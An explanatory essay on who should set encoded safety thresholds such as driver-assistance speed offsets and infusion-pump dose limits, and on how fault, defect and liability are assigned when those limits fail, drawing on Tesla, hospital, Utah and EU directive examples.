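In June a Reuters investigation found that Tesla had made its safety statistics look better than they were in order to win the Dutch approval, according to Nieuws.nl's *Reuters* (2026). NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026) reports that RDW denied the data were misleading. RDW says its own experts checked how Tesla collected the data and reviewed the statistical analysis. Outsiders cannot easily judge between the two accounts without the data.

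Some of the public evidence is weak. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or driving difficulty. If drivers turn the system on mostly in easy conditions, it will look safer than it is. RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands without any relevant incidents. The country has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, so ordinary drivers would cause about 0.1 deaths over that distance. The absence of deaths is therefore almost no evidence about the risk of a fatal crash. RDW's definition of an "incident" may also exclude speeding.

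In April RDW wrote that strict driver monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance systems. In June it wrote only that the system was "at least as safe". The weaker claim is close to what Article 39 requires, and the evidence supports it better. RDW has also made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly, which is sensible for a system whose risks are still uncertain. If those reports included the share of driving time above the true limit, broken down by offset, the agency could check whether 10% was a reasonable choice.

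### When the maker decides

In the United States, Tesla can change the threshold with a software update, without prior regulatory approval, as Electrek notes. Drivers there used to set their own offset from the speed limit. Version 14, released in October 2025, replaced the offset with fixed profiles named Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. An Electrek columnist who used to choose exactly how far over the limit to drive complains that Sloth stays below the limit and that the profiles are no substitute for a number. Both designs allow speeding, but the change moved the choice of how much from the driver to the company.

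In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can still object after a carmaker has set a threshold. In early 2022 Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars because of a feature that let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The feature worked only at junctions where every road had a limit of 30 mph or less, and only if the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla had in effect encoded a habit of many careful drivers, but state laws require a full stop. After two meetings with NHTSA, the company agreed to disable the feature by software update. Tesla knew of no crashes that the feature had caused.

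A 2023 NHTSA recall of about 363,000 Teslas covered several faults, including that the system might not adequately account for a driver's decision to exceed the posted speed limit. Under the recall, the software had to handle the driver's speed setting properly, but drivers kept the setting. NHTSA's legal task is to act against unreasonable safety risks, while the states are responsible for traffic law. A vehicle can therefore have a setting that lets it break state law and still satisfy NHTSA, unless the agency decides that the setting is dangerous.

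Approval beforehand and recalls afterwards fail in different ways. Cars had rolled through stop signs for over a year before the recall. RDW examined Tesla's system for more than a year and a half before any private owner could use it, and still approved a 50% offset that other governments rejected within months. Objectors in Europe used the approval process to get a lower offset, whereas those in America had to persuade an agency to reopen something already on the road. Loupia points out that even after a yes vote, Tesla will choose when to activate the system in France and on which cars.

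### Who writes a drug library

A pharmacist usually drafts each entry in a hospital's drug library from the drug's label, guidelines and the hospital's own practice. Doctors and nurses from the ward review it, a second person checks the units, and a medicines committee approves it. Technical staff then send the new library to the pumps. A pump in a cupboard or out of wireless range may keep the old version for weeks, so the committee's decision can take effect at different times on different pumps.

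The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, published guidelines on smart pumps in 2020. It advises hospitals to put a team from several professions, including frontline staff, in charge of the drug library, to set hard limits for high-risk drugs, and to review pump data regularly. It also recommends using the library for at least 95% of infusions. Including frontline staff is particularly useful because a nurse is likely to know if a limit triggers alerts every night for no good reason. The guidelines are voluntary, though a hospital that ignored them might find it hard to explain why after an injury.

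The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, then England's national body for investigating safety in the health service, found in a 2020 report on smart pumps that hospital trusts built their own drug libraries because there was no national one. The trusts had very different amounts of staff time and expertise for this work. Some variation is reasonable, since a burns unit may need more of a sedative than a general ward, but much of it probably depends on who happened to set the limits. Suppose a patient in shock is receiving 1.0 microgram of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute at a hospital whose hard limit is 1.5, and an ambulance takes the patient to one whose hard limit is 0.8. The new pump will not deliver the dose that has kept the patient alive, because a separate committee chose a lower limit.

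Hospitals can compare their libraries and alert data through REMEDI, a network based at Purdue University in Indiana. This helps a pharmacist find out if their limit is twice everyone else's. The comparison can show which limits need an explanation, but not which hospital is right.

The FDA clears the pump, including the software that compares a dose with the library, but does not review whether a given limit, such as 0.8 for noradrenaline, is right. Its 2026 guidance on decision support software similarly relies on clinicians to review the advice they get, which works if they have time. A nurse facing a hard limit at night cannot review the reasons for it, because the screen does not usually give any.

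The new European speed offset happens to be 10%, the same margin that the Helsinki team added to the highest usual dose of fentanyl. Doctors in Helsinki could lawfully exceed the usual dose, so the margin only spared them some alerts. But a speed limit is already the legal maximum, so every speed within the European margin is illegal.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

A government can also hand the decision to a company under a contract. In January 2026 Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose software renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions and excludes controlled substances such as opioids. Utah law lets the office relax certain rules for a company while the company tests a product.

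The software decides only whether to continue a dose that the patient's original doctor chose, but continuing it can still break a dose limit. If the estimated kidney function (eGFR) of a patient on metformin has fallen below 30 since the doctor wrote the prescription, renewing it would break a limit that the doctor respected. Someone therefore has to decide which test results the software must check before it renews a drug, and how recent they must be.

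Under the agreement between the state and the company, doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software could act alone. If they found no errors in 250, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. That might be acceptable for an allergy spray but not for a blood thinner, so using the same threshold for every class seems hard to defend. Unlike a statute, a contract lets the two sides change the threshold as soon as results come in, but patients and their doctors did not take part in writing this one.

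### Standards that leave the number blank

Engineers from different companies often write technical standards together, and regulators may later refer to these standards in law. A standard can specify which values are needed without setting them. For example, IEEE 2846, a standard for automated driving published in 2022 by an engineers' association, lists the assumptions that a safety model must include about other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake, but does not give the values.

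The following-distance formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety shows how much this leaves undecided. The table uses the earlier "less cautious" settings and changes only how hard the car in front brakes.

| Assumed braking of the car in front | Required gap at 50 km/h |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 20 m |
| 8 m/s² | 24 m |
| 10 m/s² | 26 m |

Three manufacturers could each choose a different one of these values, and all could truthfully state that their models contain the assumption the standard requires. Leaving the values open is partly sensible, since roads in Finland and Spain differ, and companies can agree on which values to list even if they could never agree on the numbers. The list also shows a regulator exactly which values to demand. But a buyer may take "complies with the standard" to mean that someone independent has checked the gap.

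A regulator can also set the number itself. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, has a table of minimum following distances, which requires 1.5 seconds, or 20.8 metres, at 50 km/h. Anyone can look this up and argue that it is too short. The drawback is that the same figure applies to a new car with excellent brakes and to a heavier one with worse brakes, until the countries involved agree to amend it.

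### Who should choose

Legislators have a strong claim to set the threshold for speed limits. The people at risk include pedestrians and children, who are not Tesla's customers and take no part in designing its cars, but whose interests a parliament is supposed to represent. A parliament that sets a 30 km/h limit has already decided how fast cars may go, and anyone who adds 10% is revising that decision. A tolerance for measurement error is no reason to aim above the limit. The usual objection is that real enforcement has always been lenient, so a car that never exceeds 30 km/h enforces a stricter law than the one people live under. German police, for example, normally subtract 3 km/h from a speed reading below 100 km/h, but they do this to protect drivers from faulty measurements.

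Legislators are worse at setting dose limits than speed limits, as Maine's opioid limit showed. There are thousands of drugs, the evidence changes, and a statute is slow to amend. A legislature can sensibly decide who approves a dose limit, what reasons they must publish and how a patient can appeal, and leave the numbers to people who can revise them more quickly.

Expert regulators can test a system and change a number in weeks. But they depend on the applicant, who has most of the data and, in Europe, can also choose which authority to approach. After Volkswagen was found in 2015 to have cheated on emissions tests, the EU gave the Commission more power to check national authorities' work. The vote on Tesla's system provided a similar check by bringing in governments that had no relationship with the company. They got a lower cap than RDW had accepted alone.

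Manufacturers know their systems best and can correct a bad threshold overnight, which is a reason to let them propose one. It is a poor reason to let them approve it, because they sell to drivers and not to pedestrians. A company that offers a driving mode called Mad Max, for example, evidently believes, perhaps correctly, that some customers want to drive fast.

Local professionals can take account of conditions that a national limit can't reflect, such as a ward full of burns patients or a street with a nursery on a blind corner. On the roads, these professionals are the engineers who recommended 30 for that street, and a percentage offset overrides their recommendations everywhere at once. In hospitals, their main problem is isolation. A small hospital with one overworked pharmacist may copy a larger hospital's library, including its mistakes. National default limits, which a hospital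 could change if it recorded a reason, would keep most of the benefit of local knowledge and spare small hospitals much of the work.

Users have the best claim to set the threshold when they alone bear the risk. People with type 1 diabetes have built their own insulin controllers from open-source software, in which the user sets the maximum insulin on board. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside et al., 2022) tested such a system in a randomised trial of 97 participants. After six months, its users spent 71% of the time in the target glucose range, against 55% in the comparison group, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia. The trial was too small to rule out rare but serious harms, and its participants had training and support. Still, it suggests that informed users can manage limits that a regulator might have expected only a manufacturer to set.

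A driver's position is different, because choosing 33 also puts other people at risk, such as a child stepping out between parked cars. That suggests letting users make a threshold more cautious whenever they like, while someone who answers to the people at risk decides how far users may relax it. The "Ease off" setting on an insulin controller and a driver's choice of 25 in a 30 km/h zone both fit this rule. The 10% offset fits only if its sole purpose is to correct for measurement error. There is a case for such a correction, since UN rules allow a speedometer to read too high but never too low, so a human driver who holds the needle at 30 may be doing 27. But if that is the reason for the margin, the regulator should set it once for each type of car, based on that type's measured error, and the driver doesn't need a setting.

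The rule also needs an exception for drugs such as vasopressors, for which a lower dose is not always safer. A nurse must be able to raise or lower the dose within minutes, so the committee should set the hard limit where only a mistake would reach it.

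## Who is liable when an encoded limit fails

In December 2017 a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee couldn't find a sedative under its brand name in a computerised drug cabinet, so she used the cabinet's override and took out a drug that paralyses the muscles instead. The patient died. The state nursing board revoked the nurse's licence, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. She said that staff at the hospital used the override every day. The hospital faced no criminal charge and settled with the family out of court.

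The case led to a penalty, professional discipline and compensation, which follow different rules and can apply to different people. A penalty punishes someone for breaking a public rule, so a speeding driver owes the fine even if they hurt nobody. Discipline determines whether a professional may keep practising. Compensation pays an injured person for their losses. When a car misreads a speed limit and hits a pedestrian, the driver may get the fine while an insurer or the carmaker pays the pedestrian.

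### Fault, defect and broken rules

A claim for compensation usually depends on fault or defect. Someone is at fault if they took less care than a reasonable person would have in their position, as a hospital might if nobody checked the units in its drug library. Defect depends on the product itself, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defective pump however careful it was. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the two tests for defect that Florida courts use. A product is defective under the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and under the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and omitting that design made the product unsafe.

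Breaking a safety rule makes fault much easier to prove. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that driving a buggy at night without the lights required by statute was negligence in itself. The same court made an exception in *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939) for two people who walked on the wrong side of a road because traffic on the correct side was much heavier.

Courts count obeying the rule in a defendant's favour, but they usually treat the rule as the minimum that care requires. A driver who hits someone at 30 km/h in thick fog can still be liable, even if that speed was within the posted limit.

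### Would a proof of compliance protect the car?

In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Althoff argue that if engineers can prove that an automated car always obeys the traffic rules, "then it cannot be held responsible in a collision". They wrote five motorway rules from the Vienna convention in a formal logic. The rules cover collisions, lane choice, speed, following distance and braking, and a program would check each one against the data in the car's black box.

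The argument works only if the formulas match the law, and these don't yet. The convention allows sudden braking only for safety reasons, but the formula requires only that the brake lights are on. A car that brakes hard on a clear motorway because its software mistook a shadow for an obstacle would pass. The following-distance formula assumes that both cars brake equally hard and at the same instant, so two cars travelling at the same speed need only a gap greater than zero. A car could follow half a metre behind another at 130 km/h and still comply.

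Rizaldi and Althoff made that simplification knowingly and noted that real braking involves a delay. They also found it hard to formalise visibility and "safety reasons", and left consulting legal experts to future work. Subsequent work in Munich fixed some of this, for example by adding a reaction time.

The collision rule's formula requires that the car's outline never overlap another vehicle's, so a car waiting in a queue breaks the rule when a lorry hits it from behind. A fully compliant car therefore can't be liable for a collision, but only because it has never been in one. To make compliance useful for deciding liability, someone would have to replace the formula with one about who caused the collision, which is usually what the court is trying to decide.

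The argument also holds only if the facts it relies on are correct. The checker takes the speed limit for each stretch of road as given, so it would approve a car that was speeding because its map showed the wrong limit.

Compliance is seldom a complete defence, even when the formulas and facts are correct. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer escapes liability if compliance with legal requirements caused the defect. A limit of 30 km/h also permits 20, so it can't be the reason a car drove too fast past a row of parked vans. Similarly, a minimum following distance always allows a car to leave more room. The defence is stronger when the law forbids the safer option, as a rigid cap on opioid doses might for a patient who has taken a higher dose for years. Some liability also doesn't depend on breaking a rule. In Germany,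 the keeper of a car, normally its owner, must compensate people the car injures even if nobody drove badly.

A checked record would still be valuable evidence. It could refute an accusation of tailgating. When two automated cars collide, the case Rizaldi and Althoff start from, it could show that only one of them broke a rule, which would give a court good reason to look at that car first.

### Why the driver gets the speeding ticket

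A Tesla driver in Parker, Colorado, told police "I wasn't driving" when they stopped the car for doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. When the police later released the video, they said driver assistance technology does not replace the driver, according to TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on'*. The person supervising such a system is still legally driving, and because speeding generally requires no intent, they can't use the fact that the software set the speed as an excuse.

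European drivers are in the same position, and the new directive won't help them recover the fine. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. A driver in Brussels who trusted a screen showing a limit of 50 km/h and got a €97 fine could at most try a contract claim against the seller.

When someone is injured, a manufacturer may have to pay even if the driver was plainly at fault. In April 2019 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, an earlier driver assistance system, went through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked SUV, killing a 22-year-old woman and severely injuring her boyfriend. The driver settled before a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added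 $200 million in punitive damages.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) shows that the car had an encoded speed limit of 45 mph away from highways, which Autopilot's cruise control enforced. The driver overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator. The car kept steering and displayed a visual alert that cruise control would not brake. It then detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but sounded no alarm and did not brake.

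Another limit appeared in the owner's manual but not in the software. The manual said that the steering feature was for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere, including on this two-lane country road. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the judge held that a jury could find this to be a design defect. Tesla could therefore be held liable for leaving this limit out of the software.

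The system's penalty for inattention was also easy to avoid. In three months the driver had collected 23 "strikeouts", each of which locks a driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. He often ended the lockout by pulling over, shifting into park and then back into drive. A nurse who restarts a blocked pump in basic mode bypasses a limit in a similar way, but may have a good reason.

Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, and the driver's testimony strongly supported this. He accepted that watching the road was his job and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, supporting Tesla's appeal, adds that Florida law judges a product by the technology of its time. It says that in 2019 carmakers did not usually restrict such systems to certain roads, watch drivers with cameras or brake automatically for hazards outside the lane. Braking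 for such hazards could also have caused false alarms and rear-end collisions.

The last point is fair. The argument about restricting Autopilot to certain roads is weaker, because the car already distinguished highways from other roads to apply its 45 mph limit. Tesla could probably have used the same information to stop drivers from turning on the steering feature. It is less certain that this would have prevented the crash, since a driver reaching for a phone might have run the stop sign anyway.

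The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. Even if the appeals court overturns the verdict, carmakers now know that a jury may not accept "the driver was responsible" as a complete answer.

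### When nobody is driving

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, officers in the state have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) tells officers to leave the notice where the car's registration papers are kept. The manufacturer must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous.

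The notice itself carries no fine. The department investigates and may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company can't fix the problem, according to The Washington Times (2026). The department can also restrict a fleet's size, area or speed, under the rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

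This suits software better than an ordinary ticket would. If one car misreads a sign, the rest of its fleet probably has the same fault, and a large company could treat small fines as a running cost. But the process begins only when an officer notices the violation. Suspending a permit is also drastic, and the department may be slow to do it over a few cars doing 35 in a 25 zone. The power to restrict a fleet's speed or area may therefore be more useful.

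Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives each approved vehicle an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding while the car drives itself, but must take over when the car gives proper warning. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer pays the injured person first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible, so the injured person doesn't have to find out whether the map or the camera was wrong.

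German law already allows driverless vehicles in approved areas. The vehicle's keeper, such as a bus company, must arrange for a human "technical supervisor" who can switch the vehicle off remotely. The keeper is also liable even when it is not at fault, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident, which is twice the usual maximum. As in the British system, the victim is paid quickly and the companies can dispute the cause later.

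### Software under the new EU directive

The new directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and the old law still covers products sold before that date. Under a literal reading, neither covers a car first sold on 9 December. Germany's implementing bill avoids this gap by applying from 9 December, as a presentation by the German medical technology association BVMed (2026) shows.

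Under the directive, software counts as a product, whether it runs in the car or on a distant server, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. Information does not count as a product, so a printed list of speed limits would not be one. But the directive treats a continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as part of the product, as long as the manufacturer controls it. A carmaker that streams speed limits to its cars would therefore probably be liable for an error in them. It is harder to say whether a hospital's table of maximum doses is software or information, and courts will have to decide.

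Manufacturers could traditionally escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale. They no longer can if the defect comes from software or updates under their control. A manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can learn and the product then learns to do something harmful. The maker of a dosing controller that adapts to its user therefore cannot escape liability by showing that the harmful behavior developed after the sale.

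An update can turn an old car into a new product if it changes the car's function and increases the risk in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original assessment. An update that lets a car sold in 2023 steer itself through cities might qualify, although the manufacturer could reply that it had planned this from the start. Tesla's cut to its speed offset would not qualify, because it reduces the risk.

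The directive's rules on evidence may matter most in practice. Claimants still have to prove the defect, their losses and the link between them. But once a claim is plausible, the manufacturer must hand over relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it malfunctioned in an obvious way. In technically complex cases, the claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

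In a claim over a misread speed limit, the claimant should ask for the camera image, the map version and the record of which source the software used, as well as the speed log. The log alone would show that the car stayed within the wrong limit.

American claimants can have a harder time. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim that a faulty Tesla touchscreen caused a crash, because the claimant had no expert witness. The court held that claims about complex software and vehicle controls require one. American courts give claimants broad access to the other side's documents, but the cost of hiring an expert to interpret them rules out many smaller claims.

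The directive doesn't cover free software that people develop outside any business, so someone whose home-built insulin controller gives too much insulin can't use the directive against the volunteers who wrote the code. A company that builds the same code into a product it sells is liable.

It also covers manufacturers and sellers, but not organisations that only use a product, such as hospitals. The European Commission proposed another directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament split in October 2026 over whether to revive it. Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be held responsible for harm as other manufacturers are, while a leading centre-right member said the EU's AI Act was already a full set of rules.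 The AI Act regulates how companies build and sell AI systems, but it gives an injured person no right to compensation.

### Clinicians, hospitals and device makers

A nurse who overrides a correct warning is not automatically at fault. A court would ask whether a reasonably careful nurse would have done the same with the information available. Since nurses override most soft alerts, an override alone is weak evidence of fault. Confirming a tenfold overdose without looking at the number would be much harder to defend. The pump's log helps distinguish these cases because it records the dose, the warning and how many seconds passed before the nurse dismissed it.

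The hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence and can also be liable for its own. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court let a jury consider the hospital's own rules and its accreditation standards as evidence of what proper care required. A drug library can serve as evidence in the same way. If the hospital set a hard limit but let staff run a third of infusions in basic mode, without that limit, a lawyer can ask why it allowed this when it thought the limit was necessary.

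The manufacturer's liability depends partly on who chose the threshold. If the hospital's committee chose a dangerous threshold against the manufacturer's advice, a claim against the manufacturer is weak. If that threshold was the pump's default, the manufacturer can reply that its manual told hospitals to review the library, but under the EU directive a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Under the directive, life-sustaining devices also carry particularly high safety expectations. The manufacturer can foresee that a busy hospital will keep some defaults, so it should choose them as if nobody will change them.

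In the United States, a patient's rights against the manufacturer can depend on how the device reached the market. A 1976 federal law prevents states from imposing safety requirements for medical devices that differ from the federal requirements. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this law bars most state claims over devices with premarket approval, which the FDA grants after a detailed review of safety and effectiveness evidence. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had refused such broad protection to the manufacturer of a device that the FDA had cleared as equivalent to one already on sale.

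Most infusion pumps are cleared through the equivalence route, so their makers can still be sued. Among insulin controllers, the MiniMed 780G has premarket approval, while Control-IQ came through a newer route for moderate-risk devices, which gives the manufacturer weaker and less certain protection from claims. Two people with the same injury from the same kind of dosing error could therefore have quite different legal rights. Even with premarket approval, a manufacturer can still be sued if it departed from what the FDA approved. None of these routes protects a hospital that set a bad threshold.

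### A car that reads 30 as 50

Suppose a supervised car first sold in 2027 mistakes a 30 km/h street for a 50 km/h one. Its screen shows 50, the driver lets it travel at 44 km/h, and it hits a pedestrian who did nothing wrong. The pedestrian's losses are 100,000 euros or dollars. A court finds the car defective and assigns two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one-third to the manufacturer.

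The driver gets the speeding fine in both Germany and Florida, but the pedestrian's claims differ.

| Claim against | Germany | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Up to 100,000 | About 33,000 |
| Driver | Up to 100,000, covered by compulsory insurance | About 67,000, if the driver has cover or money |
| Owner who was not driving | Up to 100,000, even without fault | The driver's share, up to a legal cap |

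In Germany the pedestrian can collect the whole sum from any of them, though only once, and those responsible then divide the cost among themselves. Under the directive, the driver's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the pedestrian. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share and doesn't require most drivers to insure against injuring other people, so a pedestrian hit by an uninsured driver might get only a third of the money. Under the same rule, the $42.6 million in the Key Largo case was Tesla's 33% share of total losses that the jury put at $129 million.

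The manufacturer might argue that its system met the EU's requirement to have the correct limit for 90% of the distance driven. That would be relevant to how much safety the public can expect, but not a complete defence, because no law requires the system to have the wrong limit for the other 10%. If the same error occurred on most of a city's 30 km/h streets, as testers found in Brussels, a court would have good grounds to call it a defect.

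The pedestrian must also show that the extra speed caused or worsened their injuries. With the one-second reaction time and dry-road braking used earlier, a car doing 30 km/h stops in 13 metres. If the pedestrian stepped out 14 metres ahead, the car would have stopped in time at 30 km/h, but at 44 km/h it would still have been doing about 40 when it hit them. If they stepped out 8 metres ahead, the car would have hit them at 30 km/h too, before the driver could brake. The speeding would then have made the injuries worse without causing the collision, and experts would have to estimate how much worse.

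If the car had no driver, the pedestrian's claim in Germany would change little, because the pedestrian could still claim against the keeper and the manufacturer. A Florida statute treats the automated driving system as the operator under traffic law, but software can't pay a fine or a hospital bill, so the pedestrian would still need to sue a company.

### A pump that blocks a needed dose

A patient in septic shock needs 1.0 microgram of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute, but the hospital has set the pump's hard limit at 0.8. The nurse tries twice to enter the dose, then phones the doctor. After six minutes the nurse restarts the pump in basic mode, and the patient dies the next day.

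The nurse has probably done nothing wrong. The stronger claim is against the hospital, for setting a hard limit below the dose that some patients need. Its own logs could be the best evidence. If the pump had blocked 0.9 several times in earlier months, as one did in Bogotá, the hospital had reason to suspect that the limit was too low. If the committee had recorded why it chose 0.8 and reviewed those alerts, the hospital would have a reasonable defense. The claim against the manufacturer is weaker because the pump worked as the hospital had configured it, unless 0.8 was the default or switching to basic mode took far longer than it should have.

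Causation is the main obstacle, because septic shock kills many patients whatever the pump does. Suppose experts agree that the patient had a 40% chance of survival with the right dose on time and a 25% chance after the delay. Florida requires proof that the patient would probably have survived with proper care, so at 40% the family gets nothing. Some other American states compensate for the lost chance itself. There, the family might get $150,000 on losses of $1 million, because the delay reduced the chance of survival by 15 percentage points.

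By default, German courts also require the family to prove that the error caused the death. But if the hospital made a gross error, one that a competent hospital simply should not make, and the error was capable of causing such a death, the court presumes that it did. The hospital must then prove otherwise, which is very difficult with odds like these. The claim could depend on whether setting the limit at 0.8 was an ordinary misjudgement or a gross error. A committee that had seen a dozen blocked attempts at 0.9 and left the limit unchanged would be in a much worse position than one that had seen none.
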